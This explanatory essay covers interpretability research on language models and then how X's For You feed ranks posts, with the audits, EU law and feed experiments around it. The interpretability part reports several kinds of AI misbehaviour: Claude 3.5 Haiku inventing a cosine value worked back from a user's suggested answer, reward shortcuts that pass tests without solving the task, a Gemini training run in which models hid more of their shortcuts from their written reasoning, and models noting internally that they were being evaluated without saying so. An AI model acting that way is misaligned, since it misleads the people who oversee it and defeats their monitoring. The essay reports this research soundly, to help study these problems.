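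In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. The title refers to a neuroscience study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using the standard statistics of the time, found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. They propose testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is. For addition, a natural alternative is that the model carries digits. The interventions are evidence against this, but only for a few prompts in one model. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions of Anthropic's method by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

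### Heuristics and helices

Two other groups had studied arithmetic in openly available language models and described it differently. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that the models use a "bag of heuristics". They found a small set of neurons that matter for arithmetic, each following a simple rule. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions with results between about 150 and 180 and raises the probability of answers in that range. No single rule is enough to solve the problem, but many of them raise the probability of the correct answer.

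Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), started from how the models represent numbers. They found that a number a lies roughly on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles:

position of a = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a fitted matrix. On a spiral staircase, the direction a step faces repeats at every turn while its height keeps rising. In the same way, the circle with T = 10 records the last digit, and the straight line records the size. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models combine the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b by a version of the clock algorithm, the trigonometric rule proposed for small networks that add modulo 113.

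The helix account seems to have little in common with Haiku's rough estimates and lookup tables, but working through 36 + 59 brings them closer. Suppose that each circle gives a candidate answer c a score of cos(2π(95 − c)/T), and that all four circles count equally:

| Candidate | 95 | 94 | 92 | 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| T = 5 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 |
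| T = 10 | 1.00 | 0.81 | −0.31 | 1.00 |
| T = 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Sum | 4.00 | 1.12 | −1.14 | 3.81 |

The three small circles rule out 94 and 92 but can't distinguish 95 from 85, because they represent only the last digit. The large circle makes 85 less likely but barely separates 95 from its neighbours. The straight line in the helix can also help with size. So this method, like Haiku's, combines a precise last digit with a rough size.

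Ameisen and colleagues see their features as high- and low-precision versions of the trigonometric method, and also as matching the heuristics that Nikankin's team described. But Haiku also has important features for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, which a few smooth waves don't describe well. The transcoder may have split a smooth circular representation into pieces, which would make some of its less important features artefacts. The groups also studied different models. Their three accounts are better read as describing different parts of the process than as competing algorithms. The helix describes how the model stores numbers, and the heuristics describe what individual neurons or features do with them.

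### A language model with most of its parameters at zero

Attribution graphs have to simplify a model that nobody trained to be simple. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried training models to be simple. They trained small transformers on Python code in the usual way, except that after each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. At that level, a neuron that could have taken input from 2,000 values takes input from about two on average, so a person can follow its connections by hand.

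To find the circuit for a task, the researchers searched for the smallest set of parts that could still perform it. They froze every other part at its average activation, so it carried no information about the particular input. They used 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code about equally well.

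The quotation-mark circuit is small enough to describe in full. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Many layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Deleting the circuit's few connections breaks the behaviour, and the circuit works with the rest of the model frozen.

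In a harder task, the model had to close a nested list with either one square bracket or two. The researchers found that it estimated depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. This suggested that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, which is good evidence for the explanation because the researchers had not used those inputs to find the circuit.

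However, Gao and colleagues estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Ordinary hardware is built for dense matrices, so scattered zeros save it little work. At a fixed size, making a model sparser also made it less capable. Larger models could be both more capable and easier to read, but the researchers could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. Even their best models were far less capable than Haiku. The researchers also trained sparse models to mimic the activations of existing dense ones, which could avoid the need to replace the dense models, but the results were preliminary.

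As with the taxi network, designers have to make readability an explicit goal, and for language models the trade-offs have so far been too great for commercial systems.

### Written reasoning trained on final answers

Since late 2024, many language models have written out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can influence the answer because the model reads its own words as it continues, whereas Haiku's account of carrying came after the answer and could not have influenced it. Since the intermediate steps are already in words, the attribution graph might seem unnecessary.

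A model's written steps can misrepresent how it reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and mentioned that the user had got 4. Haiku can't calculate such a cosine internally, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had calculated it. Multiplying 0.8 by 5 gives exactly 4. The attribution graph showed that Haiku had worked backwards to 0.8 from the suggested 4 and the multiplication by 5. The true cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3.

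In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek presented DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The score depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning and answer were in the required format, not on how readable the reasoning was. The model became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and often mixed English with Chinese.

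For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company first trained the model on readable examples and then added a second reward:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the reasoning

The reward largely stopped the model from mixing languages. DeepSeek compared training with and without it and found that it slightly reduced performance, but accepted the loss because people prefer text they can read. The loss may mean that switching languages sometimes helped, or only that the model now had two goals instead of one. The reward measures only one aspect of legibility, so reasoning written entirely in English can still be as misleading as Haiku's claim to have calculated a cosine.

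In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Arun Jose (2025) used a language model to grade the readability of reasoning from 14 models. Many of those trained on outcomes produced passages that neither people nor other models could follow, then returned to clear prose for the final answer. Anthropic's Claude models were an exception. Harder questions led to less readable reasoning.

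It is less clear whether the unreadable passages help the model reach its answers. When Jose made a model answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53 per cent, which suggests that the unreadable parts helped. But among repeated attempts at the same question, the less readable ones were no more likely to be right. Deleting half of a text may also disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to the content, just as zeroing neurons can disrupt a network that needs only their usual background signal. One of Jose's hypotheses is that some passages are vestigial. Reinforcement learning makes every part of a successful attempt more likely, including words that contributed nothing but happened to precede the correct answer. Another is that the passages carry information in a form that readers don't recognise. The experiments do not show which hypothesis is right.

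One response to unreadable or unwelcome reasoning is to score it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

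If the signs in the solutions give an accurate count, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention fewer of them. The run was small and wasn't used to produce a released model, which limits how well the numbers generalise. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

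Legibility and faithfulness therefore respond differently to training. DeepSeek could score the language of the reasoning directly, because anyone can check which language a word belongs to. Checking faithfulness requires evidence from outside the text, such as the solution itself or the activations, so a reward for reasoning that looks right may produce reasoning that looks right but is unfaithful.

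### The change of priorities in 2026

A complete account of a model's mechanisms is no longer the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team had long aimed to break models into components and describe how these interact, as in the graph for 36 + 59. By December 2026 it had turned mainly to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to coarser descriptions of what models do. A complete account had proved difficult, and the team was finding it practical to translate activations into text. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress.

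Anthropic shifted partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI likewise found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team also has to investigate cases where models behaved badly, which often depend on what a model represented internally when it acted.

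*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of the newer tools. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a text description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation closer to the original. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented that it was being evaluated but did not say so in its output.

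A description like this takes seconds to read, unlike a graph of hundreds of nodes. But the researchers acknowledge that the training score does not explicitly reward readable or faithful descriptions. Two models could in principle develop a private code in which words don't have their usual meanings. In practice, the descriptions became more informative over training, and the researchers confirmed their case studies by independent methods. This confirmation is essential because Haiku's story about carrying was also plausible and easy to read. According to Lindsey, such tools now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production but are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

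The team is also developing simpler instruments, such as the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The lens averages, over many positions in text, how strongly later activations respond to small changes in earlier ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions only add noise to the average. They recovered intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably by sorting activations into clusters and mostly discarding the noisy clusters.

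Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the evidence for tangled neurons, and that people can now understand most single neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. The main example is an image-recognition network whose last layer had seemed almost entirely unreadable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its claims about language models need the same controls against plausible but false explanations as any others. If it is right, researchers could trace circuits through a model's own neurons without the errors a substitute introduces, but they would still have to explain what determines which information attention moves.

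## The published code of X's For You feed

Anthropic's researchers had every parameter of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so their obstacle was interpreting what the model had learned. People who study social media feeds usually face secrecy first, because companies rarely publish how they rank posts. X, formerly Twitter, is a partial exception. Since 2023 it has released more and more of the code behind For You, its default feed. In August 2026 it added the ranking weights, which set how much each predicted user action counts in a post's score. Outsiders can now follow a post through most of the system and identify the steps that remain unexplained.

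### From thousands of posts to 35

Suppose the feed could show a viewer a photo of a dog from an account the viewer follows or an angry political post from a stranger. In the README that introduces its code repository, X (2026) describes what happens next.

A service called Thunder holds recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the viewer follows, including the dog photo. A learned model called Phoenix finds the other post by searching accounts the viewer doesn't follow. One part of Phoenix turns the viewer's history of likes, replies and other actions into an embedding, and another part turns each post into one. To compare a viewer with a post, Phoenix multiplies the matching entries of their embeddings and adds up the products. It retrieves the posts with the highest totals. For example, a viewer at (2, 1) gets a total of 6 with a post at (3, 0) and 3 with a post at (0, 3).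 As in the taxi network's hidden layer, no single entry has to have a meaning people would recognise, because rotating all the embeddings together changes the entries but not the totals.

Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the viewer has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts containing muted words. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, gives the age limit as 48 hours. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk through the August code, finds different age limits for different sources of posts.

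According to JOPR, a few thousand posts enter this process, 50 remain after scoring, and 35 reach the viewer. The 15 extra posts allow for losses to a separate set of visibility rules, which run after the ranking and let each post through, put it behind a warning or drop it. Twenty-six of these rules apply only when the viewer doesn't follow the author, so they apply to the political post but not the dog photo. Some of them rely on detectors that catch nearly all spam but also catch harmless posts. X accepts more of these mistakes for strangers' posts than for posts from accounts the viewer follows.

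### The score of two posts

To pick the 50, a second Phoenix model estimates how likely this viewer is to like each post, reply to it, report it and so on. JOPR counts about sixty predictions per post, a few of which are quantities such as seconds of viewing. The score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ wᵢ × P(action i)

Here wᵢ is the ranking weight of action i. Antipov, JOPR and Social Media Today, which relied on a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code, give the same main weights apart from rounding. The table applies six of these weights to the two posts, using invented probabilities and setting all other predictions to zero.

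| Action | Ranking weight | Dog photo: probability | Dog photo: contribution | Political post: probability | Political post: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.0500 | 4% | 0.0200 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.0250 | 3% | 0.1500 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.0100 | 1% | 0.0100 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.0200 | 0.3% | 0.0600 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.0432 | 0.2% | −0.0864 |
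| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.0023 | 0.01% | −0.0234 |
| **Sum** | | | **0.0595** | | **0.1302** |

The political post ranks above the dog photo mainly because the viewer is more likely to reply to it, although they are less than half as likely to like it. But if the model put the chance of "not interested" at 0.4 per cent instead of 0.2, the political post's score would fall to 0.0438 and the dog photo would come first.

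Other positive weights include 5 for quoting a post or sending it in a direct message, 4 for following the author, and 0.004 for each second of viewing. Muting the author has a weight of −58.8 and blocking −31.2. A predicted visit to the author's profile adds nothing to the score, according to *X published the real rules of reach* (2026).

Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will do something, not the number of people who have already done it. When the weights came out, people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code the next day to correct this. X explained that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any effect. For the dog photo, the report term is less than a twentieth the size of the like term. A weight therefore reflects both how much X values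 an action and how rare the action is, so nobody can work out X's priorities from the weights alone.

### Rules that people still set by hand

The weighted sum isn't the final score. JOPR describes five adjustments that follow it:

1. If a post's sum is negative, the system squeezes it into a narrow band just above zero. Such posts rank below all others but keep their order among themselves.
2. One little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to about position 15 or 16.
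3. Repeated posts by one author lose value. The first keeps its full score, the second 62.5 per cent, the third 43.75 per cent, and so on towards a minimum of 25 per cent. This fits the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ, where n is the number of earlier posts by that author.
4. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75 per cent of their score. The same discount applies to replies and reposts from followed accounts.
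5. A final step looks for a set of high-scoring posts that are not too similar. A single setting, currently 0.65, balances score against variety.

The stranger's political post drops to 0.0977 under the fourth rule and still ranks above the dog photo. If it were the stranger's third post in the batch, it would drop to 0.0427 and rank below the photo. Another hand-set rule raises the weight on a predicted reply to an original post from 5 to 20 when two people follow each other. If the viewer and the dog's owner follow each other, the photo's score rises to 0.1345, which is enough to rank above the political post even without the discounts on that post.

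X writes in its README that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Hand-engineered features are inputs that programmers designed one by one to help the model learn what is relevant to a viewer. The transformer now learns this from the viewer's history instead. The claim about heuristics is harder to reconcile with the August code. Besides the rules above, the code removes certain posts from recommendations because of Brazilian election law, reorders posts so that advertisements appear only next to suitable ones, and gives videos under ten seconds no credit for a quality view. It also includes SimClusters, a system from the 2023 release that sorts some 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities, and uses it to find posts from strangers. These rules are easy to read because somebody wrote each of them for a purpose, and the example of the two posts shows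 that they can decide which post comes first.

### Where the probabilities come from

Anyone can check the arithmetic in the table, but the probabilities come from a transformer. It takes the viewer's past actions and a candidate post and predicts all the probabilities at once. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released openly. The transformer's attention steps can move information from the viewer's history to a post but not from one candidate post to another, so a post's predictions don't depend on the other candidates. This lets X reuse the scores for three minutes if the viewer refreshes the feed.

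The model learns from records of what users did, so nobody has to specify what makes a post worth replying to. It might give the political post a 3 per cent chance of a reply because the viewer often argues about politics, because of the time of day, or because of some combination of factors that has no name. In the published formula, that 3 per cent adds 0.15 to the score whatever the reason for it.

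Training makes the model's predictions more accurate, but the feed ranks posts by the weighted sum of those predictions, which people at X chose. Even perfect predictions would not fix a problem with that sum. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), for example, describes a study which found that the feed treats outrage as interest. If people often reply to posts that annoy them, predicting replies more accurately will not correct that.

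### Three and a half years of releases

Twitter published its first code on 31 March 2023, about five months after Musk bought the company. Musk promised that anyone interested would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. According to *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, the system consisted of many separate services and hundreds of hand-engineered features. One rule multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else.

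In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called the release "highly redacted" but saw no sign that the published parts were inauthentic. Key settings, lists of features and the models' parameters were missing, but Messing found ranking weights in a companion repository. A predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a like (10 times in August 2026), and a reply that the post's author then engaged with counted 150 times as much as a like. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested", also had a high weight, and that Twitter had already updated the published file once.

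The next large update, in September 2025, added 65,319 lines and brought Grok, xAI's language model, into moderation and ranking. The code listed 30 ranking weights but set each to zero by default. The real values came from settings that X did not include in the release.

In January 2026, X started a new repository built around the Phoenix transformer. According to PPC Land (2026), Musk said that X would repeat the release every four weeks. The next major updates came in May and August. skills.sh's *X Algorithm Scoring* preserves the scoring function from before the May update. The function multiplies each of 18 predictions by a named constant, such as FAVORITE_WEIGHT for likes. Readers could not see how much weight likes were given.

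The May release contained a small Phoenix model that outsiders could run from retrieval to ranking. The model has two layers, four attention heads and embeddings of 256 numbers, and its archive is about 3 gigabytes. Two ordinary transformer layers of that width would need only a few megabytes, so most of the archive presumably holds learned embeddings. The release also added programs that classify posts, for instance as spam, and the code that places advertisements.

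On 13 August 2026, X added to the repository its ranking weights, visibility rules, systems for scoring spam and abuse, and the code that trains and runs Phoenix. The repository became 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also began testing a tool called Under the Hood, which lets some users download a summary of the labels that may have limited their posts' visibility over the past month. A month later, X extended the tool to restrictions required by local laws (Washenko, 2026, *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*).

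### An audit of the 2025 code

A 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits found only one that had inspected source code, and that one concerned news apps. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, audited the code of X's feed. They examined the older repository as it stood after the September 2025 update, not the one X started in January 2026. Their list of missing items therefore describes the 2025 code, and X has since published ranking weights for the newer system.

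The older repository has about 615,000 lines, too many to read from beginning to end. Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards from the finished timeline. They used X's public statements to decide which components to inspect, found the code that assembles the feed, and checked that each component was connected to it. Then they traced every signal upstream until they either found its source or came to something that X had not released. They used Claude models to search the code and verified each finding themselves. They sorted the components into four classes:

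| Class | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The rule and its numbers | The formula that scales an account's reputation from 0 to 100 |
| II | The rule, but not the numbers it runs with | The discount on strangers' posts, 0.75 unless X overrides it |
| III | That the code calls a component, and what comes back | Grok's labels for each post |
| IV | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts |

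As an example, the auditors traced a reply by a paying subscriber to a viewer who does not follow that person. They could see in full the rule that the reply must be less than 48 hours old. They could not see how an external model called Navi then predicted 15 kinds of engagement from inputs that included the author's paid status. Under the default settings, the reply's score was then multiplied by 0.75 because the viewer did not follow the author and by 0.75 again because it was a reply, which left 56.25 per cent of the score. The explicit boosts for paying subscribers from 2023 were gone, but paid status could still raise a score through the model by an unknown amount.

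Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, places where running code depends on something outside the release. The missing pieces include the ranking models, the values of the 30 ranking weights, the switches that determine which components run, and the process that classifies a post as evergreen. The code contains extra routes into the feed for evergreen posts, but they are switched off by default.

The auditors could not determine several things about Grok. When switched on, the system attached 13 annotations to each post, including whether it was spam, violent or of low quality, and how far it counted as "slop". The release did not define these terms, nor did it define political inclination, a label with values such as left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label is only for metrics and does not affect recommendations, and the auditors found nothing in the release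 that contradicts this. But the system could record how many left, right and neutral posts it had shown to each viewer, and the auditors could not trace what happened to those records. Wentworth's warning about labelled nodes in causal models applies here too, because the word "spam" in a program does not show which posts get the label.

Bekavac and Mayer also found 36 references to settings that the 2025 code did not define. The July 2023 version had defined all of these settings, although they looked at first like more secrets. X had rebuilt the feed and left three old pipelines in the repository, unconnected to anything that ran. If Bekavac and Mayer had not checked whether this code was connected, they would have reported mechanisms that X had already abandoned, including one that helped posts by verified authors reach people who didn't follow those authors.

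Their check has a limit, which they acknowledge. It follows connections within the published code, and X may run something different.

### What full disclosure would add

After the August release, much of what remains unknown about the feed is still secret, but disclosure would not make all of it understandable.

| Unknown | Obstacle now | What would remain after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Whether X runs exactly the published code | Secrecy | Nothing, if outsiders could check the live system |
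| Which settings each experimental group of users gets | Secrecy | Nothing |
| What Grok counts as "slop" (2025 code) | Secrecy | How the model applies the definition in its prompt |
| How the live ranker arrives at a probability | Secrecy and learned opacity | Learned opacity |

The accounts of the August release mention a ranker that outsiders can run, artificial data and scaled-down configurations, but no parameters from the model that ranks the live feed. With those parameters, researchers could calculate the probabilities instead of inventing them as in the table above. They could also run controlled tests. Bekavac and Mayer suggest scoring matched posts with the author's verification status switched on and off, which would show how much a paid checkmark helps. This ablation of an input would answer a question of public interest without anyone having to understand the transformer's internal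 steps.

Understanding those steps would take a research project like the ones on Leela and Haiku. Researchers could study the small model from May, though it may not work the same way as the large one. A later section describes attempts to read the features inside recommendation models.

Publishing the parameters would also create problems. JOPR reports that the system keeps a learned embedding of each user alongside the recent history, so full disclosure could reveal information about individuals. A realistic test also needs viewers' histories, which are private. Musk said in 2023 that X would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, so the published parameters might soon be out of date.

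Bekavac and Mayer point out that Grok, a language model, may give a different label if an auditor runs it again on the same post. X stored one label per post in the 2025 system, so a complete record of a ranking decision would have to include that label as well as the prompt and the parameters.

### X's case and its critics

In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, X said it wanted users to be able to check whether it holds back their posts, whether it treats people fairly, and what brings a given post into their feed. Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, told TechCrunch that people would be "fairly shocked" by how much the company was releasing. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that Coleman invited audits and criticism, and that unnamed researchers saw the code in advance.

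The release is most useful for the question about reach. The visibility rules list the labels that can keep a post out of strangers' feeds, and Under the Hood shows eligible users which labels they have received. Together they could settle many suspicions of "shadowbanning", the hidden restriction of an account. Users who want to know why they see a post can follow Coleman's suggestion and give the code and their own account data to a language model. The language model could explain the filters and the sum, but it could not reproduce the probabilities without the ranker's parameters. Fairness is the hardest of the three to check, because a system with the same written rules for everyone can still underestimate the engagement some groups' posts would get.

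Before the August release, Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg raised a similar concern in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, where he argued that the transformer-based version is less transparent than it appears. Earlier code showed preferences for Musk's posts, whereas a bias in the newer system would be inside the trained model. Publishing the ranking weights does not answer this objection. Anybody could find the line in the 2023 code that multiplied subscribers' scores by 4. If Phoenix has learned to favour subscribers, no line of code states that preference, and only tests would reveal it.

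Other critics doubt X's motives or its reliability. Fortune (2023) quoted one who called the first release "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo". Bekavac and Mayer count only two substantive updates to the 2023 code in two and a half years, which is far from regular, though Social Media Today overstates the problem when it complains that X never updated the code despite Musk's promises. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk promised in July 2026 to publish X's entire codebase and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that it matches the running system, which published code alone cannot prove.

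Publishing the formula could also help people game the feed, as the Knight First Amendment Institute warned in 2023. Within days of the August release, marketing sites were advising readers to write posts that people would want to copy and forward. X can respond by changing the weights, but unless it publishes each change, the released values will mislead people.

### "Main parameters" under European law

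X released its code voluntarily, but it also has legal duties to explain its feed. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society, including risks from the design of their recommender systems. Article 38 also requires them to offer at least one feed option that does not rely on profiling.

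Article 27 requires online platforms more generally to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems, in plain language, in their terms and conditions. These must include at least the criteria that matter most for what a user sees, and the reasons for their relative importance. A "parameter" here is a criterion such as how recent a post is, not a number inside a model.

The duty makes sense for the outer part of X's system. X can explain that it predicts replies, shares and reports, adds them up with certain weights, and applies a discount to strangers' posts. But a list of weights alone would be misleading about the relative importance of the criteria. Copying the link has 40 times the weight of a like, yet for the dog photo it added only 0.02 to the score, while the like added 0.05. It would be more accurate to report how much each term typically changes the order of posts, which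 X could measure from its own records.

It is less clear that the learned ranker has main parameters in this sense. Nobody gave it a list of criteria, and the inputs that matter most may differ from viewer to viewer and post to post. X could truthfully say that the viewer's past activity is the main criterion, but that would hardly help a user who wants to know why a particular post appeared. More specific criteria would have to come from experiments, such as removing one kind of input and measuring how the predictions change. Those experiments give averages, but an input that rarely matters overall may still decide what one person sees.

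Article 40 offers a way to run such experiments without publishing everything. Regulators can demand that very large platforms explain the design and logic of their recommender systems, and approved researchers can request the non-public data they need to study risks to society. The article does not mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in it that excludes code. They drew up specific requests based on the questions they could not answer, including requests for Grok's prompts and label definitions, a sample of stored labels, and the criteria for evergreen posts. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the act, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

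## Experiments on what feeds promote

X's published weights show what the company adds up to score each post, but not whether the finished feed favours angry posts or one political party. Experiments can show this by comparing people who get the ranked feed with people who get a different one, such as a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow. Platforms routinely run such tests themselves, and leaked documents show how much Facebook learned from its own.

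### Facebook's points system

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly exchanges between friends and relatives. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021, from internal documents, that the company gave a post 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, and 30 for a substantial comment. It then applied multipliers that depended on how the people were connected. Before multipliers, a post with 100 likes earned 100 points, while one with 10 likes and five substantial, angry comments earned 160.

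Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation and hostile content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they were posting more attacks because attacks now spread further. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had given the angry emoji five times the weight of a like. In 2019, data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. Facebook lowered the emoji's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before.

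The company's data scientists learned this by changing a number and measuring what happened, without needing to read the ranking models. Facebook responded to the reports by saying that people will exploit any optimisation, that it had a team to deal with this, and that partisan divisions had been growing since long before the platform existed. The last point may be true, but it doesn't contradict the finding about the emoji, which concerned what the feed showed people.

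Outsiders rarely have comparison groups like Facebook's. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) studied three changes to Facebook's ranking, including a 2021 update that made political and civic news less visible. It used a model fitted to data from before each change to forecast how much political content people would have seen without it, then compared the forecast with what appeared over the next one to four years. This method can show that the feed changed after an update, but elections and other events in those years may also have changed it.

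### Twitter's users without ranking

Twitter had a better comparison. When it introduced machine-learned ranking in 2016, it left a random 1 per cent of its users on the chronological feed. This group later included nearly 2 million daily active accounts. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared it with a sample of 4 per cent of the other accounts. Most of the researchers worked at Twitter. They took posts from 3,634 accounts of elected legislators in seven countries, between April and August 2020, and calculated

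amplification = (share of the ranked group who saw the posts ÷ share of the chronological group who saw them) − 1

If 3 per cent of the ranked group and 2 per cent of the chronological group saw at least one of a party's posts, the amplification was 50 per cent. A post counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

Ranking increased the reach of every major party. In six of the seven countries, it amplified the largest mainstream party on the right significantly more than its counterpart on the left. In Germany, the difference was not significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking increased the Conservatives' reach by 167 per cent and the Liberals' by 43 per cent. In Britain, the increases were 176 per cent for the Conservatives and 112 per cent for Labour. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

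But when the researchers measured politicians one at a time, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because a party's politicians can reach the same people, who count only once toward the party's reach. Suppose each party has two politicians, and on the chronological feed each politician reaches 10 different people, so each party reaches 20. Ranking doubles every politician's reach to 20. If the left's two politicians now reach the same 20 people, their party still reaches 20 and its amplification is zero, while if the right's two reach different people, their party reaches 40 and its amplification is 100 per cent. So the party figures do not show that Twitter boosted the average right-wing politician more than the average left-wing one.

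The results for American news also depended on which ratings of political leaning the researchers used. They sorted about 100 million posts linking to news articles by the leaning of the source, using ratings from two organisations. With one set of ratings, ranking favoured partisan sources over centrist ones and the right slightly over the left. With the other, partisan left sources had clearly the lowest amplification, at 10.5 per cent, and the other groups differed little from one another.

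Ranking could also affect the chronological group indirectly, because its members saw posts shared by people whose own feeds were ranked. Huszár and colleagues expect this to shrink the differences between the groups, so they think the true effects are probably larger. Twitter had also used the comparison to improve its ranking over the years, so the ranked group's treatment had changed over time.

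Huszár and colleagues could not say why the right did better, but they suggest that parties may use Twitter differently. In a statement on X's blog, the company said the cause was much harder to establish than the pattern, because it arises from the interaction between people and the platform. It said amplification is a problem if the preferential treatment comes from how the algorithm is built rather than how people interact with it. A later study by Alexandros Efstratiou and colleagues at the University of Washington also found that right-leaning accounts gained visibility. According to a summary in Quantum Zeitgeist's *Twitter*, they linked this to behaviour that ranking appeared to reward, such as provocative posting, and to attention from the platform's owner.

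Any such figure also depends on what it is compared with. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* points out that measuring amplification requires a definition of "the algorithm" and a neutral baseline. Even a simple chronological feed is hardly neutral, since it favours people who post often and at hours when their followers are awake.

### Posts people react to and posts they want

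In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested a claim that Facebook and Twitter could make, that an engagement-based feed gives people what they choose. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten posts from each person's ranked feed, hiding them as it did so. The researchers also collected the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed, mixed the two sets in random order, and asked the person about each post.

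They report differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings vary among posts in the chronological feed.

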